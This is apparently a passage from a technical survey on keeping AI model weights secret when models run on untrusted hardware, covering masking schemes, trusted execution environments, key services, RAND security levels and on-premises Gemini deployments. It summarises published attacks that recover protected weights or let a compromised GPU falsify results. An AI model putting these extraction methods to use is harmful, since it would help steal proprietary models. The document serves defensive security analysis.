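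A client might also cheat by returning wrong results to see how the final answer changes. To catch this, the trusted machine picks a secret random number and multiplies the exposed weights by it in advance. In the example, the number could be 3, which gives (6, 3). When the client returns 18 for (8, 2), the trusted machine checks that 3 × 18 equals 6 × 8 + 3 × 2. Both are 54. If the client had returned 19, the first number would have been 57 and the check would have failed. A real layer has thousands of outputs, so the trusted machine picks a random number for each and compares the totals. With a prime of about two billion, a wrong result has about a one in two billion chance of passing one check, and further checks reduce that chance.

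These proofs describe a simple network in which every layer is split. SLIP's cost estimate assumes that only about a third of the layers are split and that the client has the others whole. To let the client run a whole layer that follows a split one, the trusted machine has to send it that layer's input unmasked. The client therefore sees the input and output of each run of split layers, which is more than black-box access gives it. If a single split layer sat between two whole ones, the mask would be useless, since the client would know that layer's input and output. A long run of split layers may be much harder to solve, but the SLIP-SEC proofs don't cover that case.

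### The cost of fresh masks

To find a mask's effect, the trusted machine has to multiply the mask by the exposed weights, which is the same work the client was supposed to take over. The trusted machine can do this in advance, perhaps when its processors are idle.

Refael and colleagues estimated the cost for a simplified version of Llama 2 with 224 matrices, 70 of them split, and an input of 32 tokens. By their count, the trusted machine does 3.7 billion operations, about 1.5% of the total. Working out the effects of fresh masks would add

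$$70\times2\times4096^2\times32\approx75\ \text{billion}$$

operations, or 31% of what the whole model needs. The estimate leaves these out and counts only the work of combining 50 noise vectors into each mask. If the owner split every layer, as the proofs require, preparing the masks would take about as many multiplications as running the model on the trusted machine.

TEE designers have an even stronger incentive to save this work, since their trusted machine is slow. One shortcut is to store a small, fixed set of random vectors along with their effects, and mix them in new proportions for each mask. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) showed that this shortcut breaks the protection. It also reported that, for Llama-3-8B with a 128-token prompt, the first token took 187 seconds with fresh masks and 3.61 seconds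 with a fixed set of vectors.

Masks built from a fixed set of vectors all differ, but they lie in the same few directions. Suppose every mask is a multiple of (5, −2). Then twice the first number plus five times the second is the same with or without the mask, because 2 × 5 + 5 × (−2) = 0. The true input (3, 4) and the masked input (8, 2) both give 26. In the Llama-3-8B layer that Saini and colleagues attacked, the inputs have 14,336 dimensions, and masks built from ten vectors hide only ten of them. The attacker can learn which ten from a handful of masked messages.

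Saini and colleagues first attacked a system modelled on TransLinkGuard, which shuffles the weights and masks the inputs. They recovered the secret order and then the weights, which gave them a fully reusable copy of Llama-3-8B. The copy scored 82.34% on school maths problems, the same as the original, and wrote 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected system. Recovering one layer's secret order took about 6 minutes, or 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. Using larger sets of vectors, or selecting from them at random, only delayed the attack. Unlike the attacks on ArrowCloak, this one doesn't need a public ancestor, so a model trained from scratch would be just as exposed.

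The second attack was on SOTER and TSQP, which use fixed sets for hidden test inputs, mixed with the real ones to check that the GPU is computing correctly. Saini and colleagues could tell the test inputs from the real ones, so someone controlling the GPU could return correct results for the tests and falsify everything else.

Both attacks ran on simulations of the protocols. SOTER's designers used a fixed set of ten test inputs, but Saini and colleagues added the fixed set of masks to TransLinkGuard themselves because they argued the system would be too slow without one.

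Saini and colleagues list SLIP among the systems that mask data, send it out and restore the result, but they didn't attack it. SLIP's protocol requires a new, fully random mask each time, and their method doesn't work against such masks. But if a developer matched the cost estimate's figures by reusing the same 50 noise vectors, the system would have the weakness they exploited.

### A connection at every split layer

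Refael and colleagues put the total time for their example at 222 milliseconds, made up of 150 on the client's machine, 71 on the network and under 1 on the server. They simulated this rather than measuring it on a working system, and the network figure is much too low. It includes the 35-millisecond network delay only once, although the client and the server have to exchange messages at each of the 70 split layers, one after another. The amount of data is also larger than the result implies. With the paper's own inputs, the two parts are

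$$70\times0.035\ \text{s}\approx2.5\ \text{s},\qquad \frac{141\times4096\times32\times4\ \text{bytes}}{25\ \text{MB/s}}\approx3\ \text{s}$$

where 141 is the number of transfers. So the example would take between five and six seconds. When the model writes its answer it handles one token at a time, which reduces the data but not the delay. A 100-token answer would take more than four minutes. A developer could handle several matrices in one exchange and split fewer layers, but a conversation would still be slow over an ordinary internet connection. Refael and colleagues themselves suggest using the method sparingly where people need immediate responses, and more freely for jobs like summarising or indexing documents.

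If the trusted machine is remote, SLIP also has the main drawbacks of a hosted model for the client. It needs a connection, and it gives the client's question to both machines in plain form. In return, the owner can count queries and close accounts, as a hosted provider can.

If the owner puts the withheld part in a TEE on the client's machine, the data stays local and the network delay disappears. But the owner then has to trust the client's hardware again, and the TEE has to prepare the masks or receive them from the owner's server.

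### Splitting the model before training it

SLIP's tests don't cover attacks that use a public model. If the owner fine-tuned a public model, the attacker can calculate the largest components of the public model's matrices and use them in place of the missing ones. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the result could be close to the real model.

*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which extends *No Privacy Left Outside*, the source of the black-box yardstick, tested earlier ways of splitting a network against attackers with public models. The earlier designs put the first, middle or last layers, the largest weights, or the non-linear steps in the TEE. Attackers who could see the rest built surrogates 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as those built with black-box access. With no protection, the figure was 4.57, so some of the splits gave almost no protection.

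Li and colleagues attribute this to the owners splitting the model after training it. By then, the private training had changed weights throughout the network, so no choice of layers could separate the private part cleanly. The best choice also varied by model and dataset.

TEESlice instead splits the model before training it on private data. The owner starts with a public model as the backbone and adds small private "slices". Only the slices learn from the private data, and a pruning step then removes as many of them as it can without losing too much accuracy. The backbone runs on the GPU and the slices run in the TEE. The client can read every weight on the GPU, but those weights are already public. One-time masks hide the numbers that pass between the two parts.

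According to Li and colleagues, TEESlice protects a model as well as a TEE that holds all of it, with about a tenth of the computation and no measurable loss of accuracy. The masks reduce this saving, because somebody still has to compute their effects in advance. For language models, the slices are *LoRA adapters*, small matrices that developers train alongside a frozen model.

Exchanging data with the GPU at every adapter is slow. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps only the most sensitive adapters in the TEE, in a slimmed-down form, and leaves the rest on the GPU. To choose them, it adds random noise during training to find out which adapters matter most to someone stealing the model, and ranks them by reinforcement learning. Attackers' surrogates were right about 39% of the time, the same as when the TEE held everything. Compared with earlier split designs,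 answers came two to three times as fast and the TEE needed a quarter of the memory. But some privately trained weights are back on the GPU, so the owner depends on the ranking being right for future attacks as well as the tested ones.

Both designs protect only what the owner added to a public model. *CoreGuard* (2024) argues that shielding the adapters alone works mainly for traditional single-task models. A company that trained a general model from scratch has no public backbone to give the client, so under TEESlice's rule its whole model would have to stay in the TEE.

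## The Anthropic and Pattern Labs design: weights that decrypt only inside a verified server

A TEE on a server can be large enough to hold a whole model, so the owner doesn't have to disguise the weights or divide them between machines. In June 2025, Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic published a white paper describing such a server. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and the key that decrypts them goes only to a TEE that has shown which software it is running. An owner could use the design at a cloud provider, at a smaller provider close to its users, or on a customer's own premises.

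The paper is a reference design for engineers to build on, and it reports no speed measurements or attempts to break in. It assumes an attacker may control everything outside the TEE, as a customer does when the server is in the customer's own building.

### From an encrypted file to an answer

The untrusted side of the server runs ordinary programs that start the TEE and carry data in and out. The TEE has no network connection of its own and can communicate only with these programs, through one fixed channel. The TEE runs a *loader*, a program that decrypts a model and uses it to answer questions. The loader contains no secrets, because a customer could take it apart and find them. It receives the weights and the architecture as data, so the same loader can run many different models.

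Two keys protect the weights. A *data key* encrypts the file, and a *wrapping key* encrypts the data key. The wrapping key stays in a *key service*, a system that stores keys and uses them only for requests its rules allow. The encrypted ("wrapped") data key can then travel with the file, since it is useless without the key service. From there, the process works as follows:

1. The owner copies the encrypted file and the wrapped data key to the server.
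2. The server starts the TEE. As each piece of software loads, from the first start-up code to the loader, the system computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if even one bit of the software does.
3. The loader generates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the TEE.
4. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the fingerprints and the public key.
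5. The loader sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to the key service over an encrypted connection.
6. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the versions that the owner has approved. If they match, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the TEE's public key and sends it back.
7. The loader decrypts the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights with the data key, and is ready for questions.

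A toy version of RSA, a common form of public-key encryption, shows what happens in the last two steps. Suppose the TEE's public key is the pair 3 and 33, its private key is 7, and the data key is the number 4. The key service raises 4 to the third power, divides by 33 and sends the remainder. The TEE raises what it receives to the seventh power and again takes the remainder:

$$4^3=64\equiv 31 \pmod{33},\qquad 31^7\equiv 4 \pmod{33}$$

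The untrusted side relays the 31 but can't recover the 4 from it without the private key. In this example, anyone could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are far harder to factor.

The public key has to be part of the signed attestation. If it were sent separately, the customer could substitute their own public key and receive a data key that they could decrypt. Generating a new key pair at every start also prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation, as the random number does in the first section's example. Someone who resends yesterday's attestation gets a reply that can be decrypted only with yesterday's private key, which was lost when the TEE shut down.

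Bartock and colleagues built this workflow on a virtual machine in Microsoft's cloud, using Intel's server TEE, and ran an encrypted model on sample health data. They divided the checking among three services. Intel's attestation service examines the TEE's report and issues a token, a key broker compares the token with its own list of approved values, and a key manager applies a second, independent policy before giving the broker the key. This makes a mistake in one policy less likely to expose the model, but the owner also depends on Intel to run its service honestly and keep it available.

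Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a project that packages the encrypted weights as a container image, the format companies already use to distribute much of their server software. The client also checks the TEE's attestation before sending it any data. Red Hat presents the project as work in development, not as a supported product.

### Where the key service runs

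The key service decides who can decrypt the weights, so whoever controls it can get a reusable copy without attacking the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it:

| Place | Main advantage | What the owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider that also runs the model | May have built-in support for checking attestations | The provider, and everyone who can change the rules in the owner's cloud account |
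| The owner's own machine | Nobody at the provider can change the rules | The owner's own key software, and a connection over an outside network |
| Inside the TEE, beside the loader | The key never leaves the protected memory | The TEE, and key software that is hard to build there |

The cloud provider's key management service is the most convenient option. But an attacker who takes over a model owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud can find the encrypted weights in storage, see which key protects them, and edit the rules to let the attacker's own account decrypt them. The TEE doesn't prevent this, even when it works as intended.

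The owner can run the key service on its own machine to protect against such an edit by the provider. It then has to build software that guards the keys and checks attestations correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a challenging engineering task. If the software accepts a signature it should reject, an attacker can replace the loader with a malicious one and still receive the key.

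On a customer's premises, the customer takes the cloud provider's place. Software rules alone can't protect a key service that the customer controls, because the customer could change the rules. The model's owner therefore has to run the key service itself or put it inside the TEE.

If the owner runs the key service, the server needs a connection each time it starts, but not necessarily while it answers questions. The owner can log every key release and refuse the next one if a customer stops paying or a flaw is discovered. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights. These controls don't remove the weights from a TEE that has already loaded them. To do that, the owner would need a loader that stops by itself after a fixed time, or a customer willing to switch it off.

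Putting the key service inside the TEE removes the outside connection, but some TEEs have no permanent storage of their own for a key. The key then exists only in the TEE's encrypted working memory, so the TEE has to stay on. After a power cut, the encrypted file would be unreadable and the owner would have to deliver the weights again. The owner also can no longer approve each start. This arrangement suits an owner who worries more about its own accounts and staff than about a customer who keeps using the model without permission.

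### Bringing the accelerator inside the boundary

So far the weights have reached only the TEE on the server's main processor, but the accelerator needs them too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe four arrangements. The first two need an accelerator with its own confidential-computing features, while the other two attach an ordinary accelerator to the main processor's TEE.

| Arrangement | Path of the weights | Main drawback |
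|---|---|---|
| The accelerator obtains the key itself | Encrypted until they are inside the accelerator | The accelerator has to handle attestation and decryption on its own |
| The main processor and the accelerator each have a TEE | Decrypted in the processor's TEE, then encrypted again for the accelerator | A flaw in either TEE exposes the weights |
| Hardware lets only the TEE use the accelerator | Unencrypted between the two chips | Someone could observe the connection |
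| The whole virtual machine is the TEE, with the accelerator attached | Unencrypted between the two chips | The operating system and its services are inside the boundary |

The first arrangement requires the least trust, because the main processor only passes on encrypted data and needs no TEE. Nvidia's chips use the second arrangement. According to Red Hat, the GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory, and hardware firewalls keep the host's operating system out of it. The processor's TEE encrypts the weights before they cross to the GPU.

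The GPU's protection depends on the main processor's. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs rely on the processor's TEE to isolate memory and verify code. Someone who breaks the TEE on an Intel or AMD processor could therefore probably reach weights on an Nvidia GPU. The draft calls for accelerators that can block the host's access whatever software the host runs, and it cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the main processor.

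ASGARD, the phone design that gives a virtual machine sole use of the NPU, resembles the last two arrangements. Few people could tap the connection between processor and accelerator inside a phone's chip, but in a server the two are usually separate parts on a circuit board. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that leaving this connection unencrypted is not completely secure. The owner also has to switch off the accelerator's debugging tools, such as memory dumps and performance counters, which can reveal what it is processing.

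The largest models do not fit in a single accelerator's memory. Nvidia's H100 typically has 80 gigabytes, so a two-terabyte model would need at least 25 of them, exchanging intermediate results over fast links. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper does not cover the security of these links. In *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, a talk at the 2025 USENIX Security conference, Egan listed secure links between accelerators among the problems that still needed work from security experts, along with attestation and key management for whole clusters. Thiergart and colleagues would require the accelerators to encrypt everything they send one another.

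### Code that everyone can inspect

A TEE protects whatever code it runs, even code that leaks data. If a loader decrypted the weights and then sent them over the channel to the untrusted side, the hardware would still protect the loader's memory and correctly attest to its fingerprint. Attestation only identifies the program, so someone still has to verify that the program is harmless.

Weights can leak in ways that aren't obvious. RAND (2024) gives the example of a function that returns a single weight when given its position. A developer might want one for debugging, but anyone who can call it often enough can collect the whole model. RAND also warns about code that lets a user run the model with any scoring formula and see the score, because a skilled engineer could work out the weights from the scores.

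The model owner wants to know that the loader's code doesn't give away the weights, and the client wants to know that it doesn't keep the client's questions or send them to the owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore propose that the owner and the operator share the source code, or publish it so that the client can read it too. Publishing it also helps people looking for flaws, but a customer who has the program could study it anyway.

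Reading the source code isn't enough, because the TEE runs a program compiled from it, and whoever compiles it could add something first. If the model owner compiles it, the customer can't be sure the program doesn't copy their data, and if the customer does, the owner can't be sure it doesn't copy the weights.

A *reproducible build* solves this problem. The parties agree on the source code and on the exact version of every tool, and each of them compiles the program separately. If all the results are identical, they have the same fingerprint, which is the one the key service should accept:

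$$\text{inspected source}\;\rightarrow\;\text{identical builds}\;\rightarrow\;\text{one fingerprint}\;\rightarrow\;\text{key release}$$

Two untampered builds of the same source can differ because many tools write the date or a folder name into the finished program. The program is usually then put into a container image and then into the TEE's own format, and every stage has to give the same result each time. Where that isn't possible, the parties can use software that compares the compiled program with its source, or adopt a program that an independent organisation has built and vouched for. Both are weaker than an exact match because they depend on somebody's analysis or reputation.

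Attackers can also target the build tools themselves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 Black Hat conference talk showing that the setup for one kind of TEE downloaded its build tools over an unencrypted connection. Anyone able to alter the download could have inserted malicious code into every program that developers built with those tools. A reproducible build doesn't catch this if all the parties use the same corrupted tools.

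The amount of code may be the bigger obstacle. The loader needs software to run the model, and the popular packages for this are large and depend on many others. RAND doubts they would pass a strict security review and expects that securing or replacing them would take an owner a great deal of work. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only what the loader needs. Because the loader isn't tied to a particular model, the parties don't have to inspect it again for every new set of weights.

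### Risks from the hardware and risks from the builder

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into two kinds. *Systemic* risks, for example a flaw in a processor's memory isolation, come with the hardware and software the builder relies on. The builder creates *introduced* risks, for example a bug in the loader, through poor design or settings.

The systemic risks include side channels, faults in the accelerator's protections, parts tampered with before delivery, and the theft of a key that signs attestations. An attacker with such a key can forge an attestation for a TEE that doesn't exist, as in the TEE.fail attack discussed later. The model owner can do little about most of these risks except install the manufacturer's fixes quickly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that some may fall outside the design's threat model. Their list includes physical attacks, such as cold-boot attacks.

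Broken cryptography is another systemic risk. A customer can save both the encrypted weights and the messages that deliver the data key. If the public-key encryption on those messages were later broken, the customer could recover the key and decrypt the weights, even if the cipher on the weights were still secure.

The introduced risks are more varied, and several of them let an attacker avoid the hardware protection entirely. Developers can usually start a TEE in a debug mode that lets them watch the program run. If the key service releases the data key to a TEE in this mode, the customer can watch too. An owner might also leave a rule in the key service that allows decryption outside the TEE, perhaps for testing. Or the owner might let too many employees edit the rules, in which case tricking one of them may be enough to get the weights.

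Old versions of the loader cause a less obvious problem. Suppose version 1 has a bug that lets a client read its memory. The owner fixes the bug in version 2 and sends it to every customer, but forgets to remove version 1's fingerprint from the approved list. A customer who kept version 1 can still run it on sound hardware. The attestation is accurate, so the key service finds the fingerprint on the list and releases the key, and the customer uses the bug to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", "enclave" being another word for a TEE.

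The remedy is to remove the old fingerprint at once, but then a customer who hasn't updated can't restart its server. An owner with many customers will be tempted to allow a grace period, during which attackers can still exploit the flaw. Removing the fingerprint also doesn't stop copies of version 1 that are already running with the weights in memory. If the key service is inside the TEE, the owner may not be able to remove the fingerprint remotely.

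The size of the weights creates a risk because a cipher can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data with one key. AES-GCM, a widely used method that the paper mentions, can encrypt about 69 gigabytes in a single operation, so a two-terabyte model must be split into at least 30 pieces. Pieces encrypted with the same key each need a different starting number. If two share one, anyone can combine them so that the encryption cancels out, as reused masks do in SLIP.

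The prototype by Bartock and colleagues shows how easily such weaknesses can arise. To keep the demonstration simple, the instructions store administrator passwords in an unencrypted file and turn off the check that the program is connected to the real key broker. The draft warns against storing secrets this way in a real system, but a developer who copied the demonstration's settings into one would introduce two of the problems in this section, even if the hardware worked correctly.

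### RAND's two highest security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security companies and AI companies for its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report defines each security level by the attackers a system at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
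| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also needs everything from the lower three. At SL4, RAND asks for confidential computing "when available" and sets three conditions:

- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- A key that the TEE generates, and that exists only inside it, encrypts the weights.
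- The TEE runs only signed code that somebody has specified and inspected in advance, and this code outputs nothing except the model's response.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude from the second condition that SL4 and SL5 effectively require a key service inside the TEE. The first condition is harder to meet. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs lacked protection against physical attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the threat models for commercial products still excluded such attacks. An owner who followed the white paper exactly but used those products would therefore still fall short of what RAND wants from a TEE at SL4.

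SL4 also requires much more than a TEE. The weights must be on machines with no other use, in a room without untrusted devices, and guards and digital systems must prevent any one or two people from reaching the weights without further approval. RAND calls for four layers of security, each able to hold if all the others failed, and a security team of about 100 people. A model owner could perhaps arrange this in its own data centre, but on a customer's premises it would depend on guards who work for the customer, the party the owner is trying to keep out.

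Another SL4 measure is a physical limit on how much data can leave the protected machines, for instance through cables with little capacity. RAND suggests that the total for a year might be 5% of the size of the weights. For a model of two terabytes, that is 100 gigabytes a year:

$$\frac{0.05\times2\ \text{TB}}{31.5\ \text{million s}}\approx3.2\ \text{kB/s}$$

At roughly four bytes of text per token, 3.2 kilobytes per second is about 800 tokens a second, or around 30 simultaneous answers at 25 tokens a second each. That might be enough for one department but not for a large company. RAND also advises owners to assume that a thief could use a compressed copy, which would lower the limit further. A customer hosting the server on its own premises could replace the cable, so the limit there would have to be built into a sealed machine.

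For SL5, RAND proposes storing the weights either on a completely isolated network or in a new kind of sealed device, modelled on the *hardware security modules* that guard the most sensitive encryption keys. The device would return the model's answers and allow limited fine-tuning, but its hardware would have no way to output the weights. A tamperproof case would protect it from physical attack. RAND expected every copy in everyday use, including those on customers' premises, to be in such a device. The weights themselves, not only the keys, would have to stay inside it. The white paper's design keeps the encrypted weights in ordinary storage, so it would not meet this requirement even with perfect hardware.

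RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step. The RAND report and the white paper aren't independent endorsements of it, however, because Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report.

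RAND has since kept the levels for weights and extended the framework with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which proposes five similar levels for the methods and know-how behind AI systems. A thief may be able to learn these from a short conversation. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, calls for a national effort to reach the top level.

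A different organisation, the non-profit SL5 Task Force, has developed SL5 in the most detail. It produced the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, and wants AI companies to be able to reach the level by 2028 or 2029. The group plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its design puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Only signed code may run on the accelerators there, and a physical limit on outgoing data is the last line of defence.

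The draft also describes an attack that inspecting the loader one function at a time would miss. An attacker who controls the host might combine permitted operations, each harmless by itself, into a sequence that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues say that current accelerators cannot prevent this. They suggest having the chip's built-in software enforce an approved order of operations, or merging the operations into larger blocks that somebody has checked as a whole.

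The draft is mainly about models that an AI company uses internally to automate its own research, whereas RAND imagined sealed devices that could go to customers. The network it describes has no publicly accessible parts, and every site must have shielded rooms, double-door entrances and at least two vetted people present at all times. To join, a customer's server room would in effect have to become one of the AI company's own secure sites.

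## Gemini and SpaceXAI models in customers' own data centres

Google already sells a closed frontier model that runs in customers' own buildings. Shirodkar (2025) announced in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that Gemini, Google's main family of models, would run on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that customers install on their own premises. According to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*, no other company had offered a proprietary frontier model this way, including Anthropic and OpenAI with their latest models at the time. The customer physically possesses the machine that computes with Google's weights, which is the situation Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed for.

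### What customers can buy

Google offers two versions of Distributed Cloud. In the connected version, Google manages the software over a network while the customer owns the hardware. The *air-gapped* version has no link to Google or the public internet.

| | Connected | Air-gapped |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The customer's own, of a type that Google certifies | Google supplies it |
| Network | Needs a constant internet connection | None |
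| Gemini in August 2025 | Preview | General sale |
| Latest status | Gemini 3 on Dell servers in preview, May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash on general sale, October 2026 |

The first customers included three Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). They could choose between Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The more recent announcements mostly concern Flash, Google's smaller and faster line. In *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, Sambi (2026) announced a preview of the latest Flash models on Blackwell GPUs for connected customers. In May, Nvidia reported that "Gemini 3.0" was in preview on Dell's new PowerEdge XE9780 server. Dell called the model Gemini 3 Flash, according to Fierce Network's *Dell builds a sovereign AI stack for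 the on-prem era*. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* that Gemini 3.5 Flash went on general sale for air-gapped customers by the end of October.

SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is at an earlier stage. At the same Dell conference in May, Nvidia said that SpaceXAI would bring its latest models to Dell's AI servers, and that Nvidia's confidential computing would protect the weights and the customer's data. Neither Nvidia nor Dell gave a date. Computer Weekly's *As AI costs spiral, Dell pitches return to on-premise datacentres* describes the plan as covering "on-premise or hybrid environments". In a hybrid environment, some of the work could happen on SpaceXAI's own computers, in which case SpaceXAI might not have to give customers all its weights.

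### What the companies publish about the weights

In the connected version that Google Cloud documents, the customer buys a Dell server with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, then gives Google the server's identification numbers. A Google technician must install the software on site. Gemini runs in *confidential virtual machines*, which the processor protects as TEEs, and Google checks their attestation through an Intel service. In June 2026 the documentation listed only Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it described an older configuration than the one Dell and Nvidia announced in May.

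According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, these measures are meant to protect "model weights and prompt data in use". In its description of the system, Google doesn't explain who holds the key to the weights, how it encrypts them in storage, or whether it checks the GPUs' attestation as well as the processors'. An outsider would need these details to compare the product with the white paper's design.

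Google's public material on the air-gapped version is mainly about the customer's data. In its security paper, Google promises two or more layers of encryption on that data and lets the customer manage the keys. This encryption can't hide the weights from a customer who holds the keys. Shirodkar and Sambi also present the product as a way for customers to keep control of their data, and Fierce Network describes Dell's version in terms of sovereignty, attestation and data residency. Google may well protect the weights on air-gapped servers too. SiliconANGLE reports that the platform supports confidential computing on processors and GPUs, but describes it as protection for "sensitive data".

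Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* is much more direct, naming weight theft by the infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk for model providers and offering confidential computing as the remedy. But Nvidia sells the chips, and its statements describe what the hardware can do. A model owner can still leave a feature off or configure it badly.

### How Nvidia's GPUs protect a model

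Nvidia builds a private signing key into each GPU at the factory. According to Nvidia's 2026 account of the Blackwell generation, the key is never visible to software, firmware or the host computer. The GPU uses it to sign an attestation report on its own state.

Nvidia's attestation service checks the GPU's report together with one from the processor's TEE, which can be Intel's or AMD's, and compares both with a list of known good values. Both checks are needed because a customer could otherwise attach a GPU with its protection switched off and read the weights there, or read them in the processor's memory on their way to the GPU. The owner releases the decryption key after both reports pass, usually only once, when the server starts.

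After that, the processor and the GPU encrypt what they send each other. Nvidia lists encryption of NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, as a feature of its Blackwell-generation B200 and B300 systems. The server in Google's documentation has eight H200s, from the older Hopper generation, so the connections between them are probably unencrypted.

On Hopper GPUs, the weights are also unencrypted in the GPU's memory, behind the hardware firewalls that Red Hat describes. The memory chips are in the same package as the processor, which makes them much harder for an attacker to tap than a server's separate memory modules. For Blackwell, Nvidia describes the signing key, attestation and encrypted links, but doesn't mention encryption of GPU memory. *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture* refers to "memory-encrypted AI workloads", but doesn't distinguish the GPU's memory from the main processor's.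 An owner worried about physical attacks would want written confirmation of which memory is encrypted.

*Building a Zero-Trust Architecture* also lists what the design does not cover, including flaws in the program that runs the model and a customer switching off the server.

### What the protection costs in speed

Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal inference performance with confidential computing switched on. It tested Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, on a B300 system with Intel's TEE. Each answer was 1,024 tokens long, and Nvidia varied the prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests.

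| Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost, 1,024-token prompts | Throughput lost, 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of the fourteen settings reach 98%. The average is about 95% with short prompts and 97% with long ones, which is still a small loss. The delay between tokens increased by similar amounts. Nvidia says it also measured the time to the first token, but it doesn't include those results in its table.

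A customer might see a slightly worse result than Nvidia did, for two reasons. Nvidia compared a protected virtual machine with an unprotected one, so the figures exclude the performance lost by using a virtual machine at all. The figures also reflect recent changes to the software that runs the model, which Nvidia made or supported to reduce the losses, so a customer with older software would probably lose more.

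According to Nvidia, the main cause of the slowdown is often the extra time it takes to send each job to the GPU securely. This time hardly depends on the size of the job, so small jobs are slowed by the largest percentage. If protection adds 5 microseconds to each job, a 50-microsecond job takes 10% longer and a 500-microsecond job takes 1% longer. Software can reduce the slowdown by bundling many small jobs into one.

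The other cause is the encrypted link between processor and GPU, which carries less data per second than an unencrypted one. This makes little difference to a chatbot, because a page of text is tiny and the weights stay in the GPU. It matters more for work that repeatedly sends large inputs to the GPU.

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2025) independently tested the earlier H100 in *Confidential LLM Inference*. They found that throughput fell by 4 to 8%, and that the loss shrank as prompts grew and the GPU handled more requests together. This fits the explanation based on small jobs. Nvidia's own figures fit it only partly, since with short prompts the loss grew from 2.0% at four requests to 7.5% at 128. The two tests used different chips, software and models, so a model owner would have to measure its own workload.

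Chrapek and colleagues also ran Meta's Llama 2 models without a GPU, entirely inside the TEEs of Intel server processors. With one processor, the TEE that protects a whole virtual machine reduced performance by 5.5 to 10.7% compared with an ordinary server. Part of that loss came from using a virtual machine, which reduced performance by 1.8 to 5.4% even without protection. An older kind of Intel TEE, which protects a single program, reduced performance by 4.8 to 6.2%, but the researchers found it harder to use with complex software.

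The losses were much larger, at 12 to 24%, when the model was spread over two processors. Everything that passes between the processors has to be encrypted and checked, and the TEE software also couldn't keep each processor's data in the memory nearest to it. The 70-billion-weight model needed two processors because it was too big for one processor's memory, and it took longer than the researchers' standard of 200 milliseconds per word, which is roughly reading speed.

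Chrapek and colleagues conclude that a CPU's TEE can sometimes be cheaper or more secure than a protected GPU. This may suit a company with a small model that it fine-tuned on private data. A frontier model needs GPUs, and a performance loss of a few per cent is unlikely to decide whether its owner sells to a customer.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

Google hasn't explained publicly how it decides which servers may decrypt Gemini, and other model owners would have to write their own rules. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published a proposed standard for such rules, the Weight Custody Manifest. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, said in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard "protects the model from the customer". He explains how it works in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model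 Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

The manifest is a file supplied with the model that identifies the weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them, including the fingerprints of approved software and the hardware evidence a server must provide. Both the company that built the model and a *custodian*, who runs the key service, sign it. In a customer's data centre, the model's owner would want a custodian who doesn't answer to the customer.

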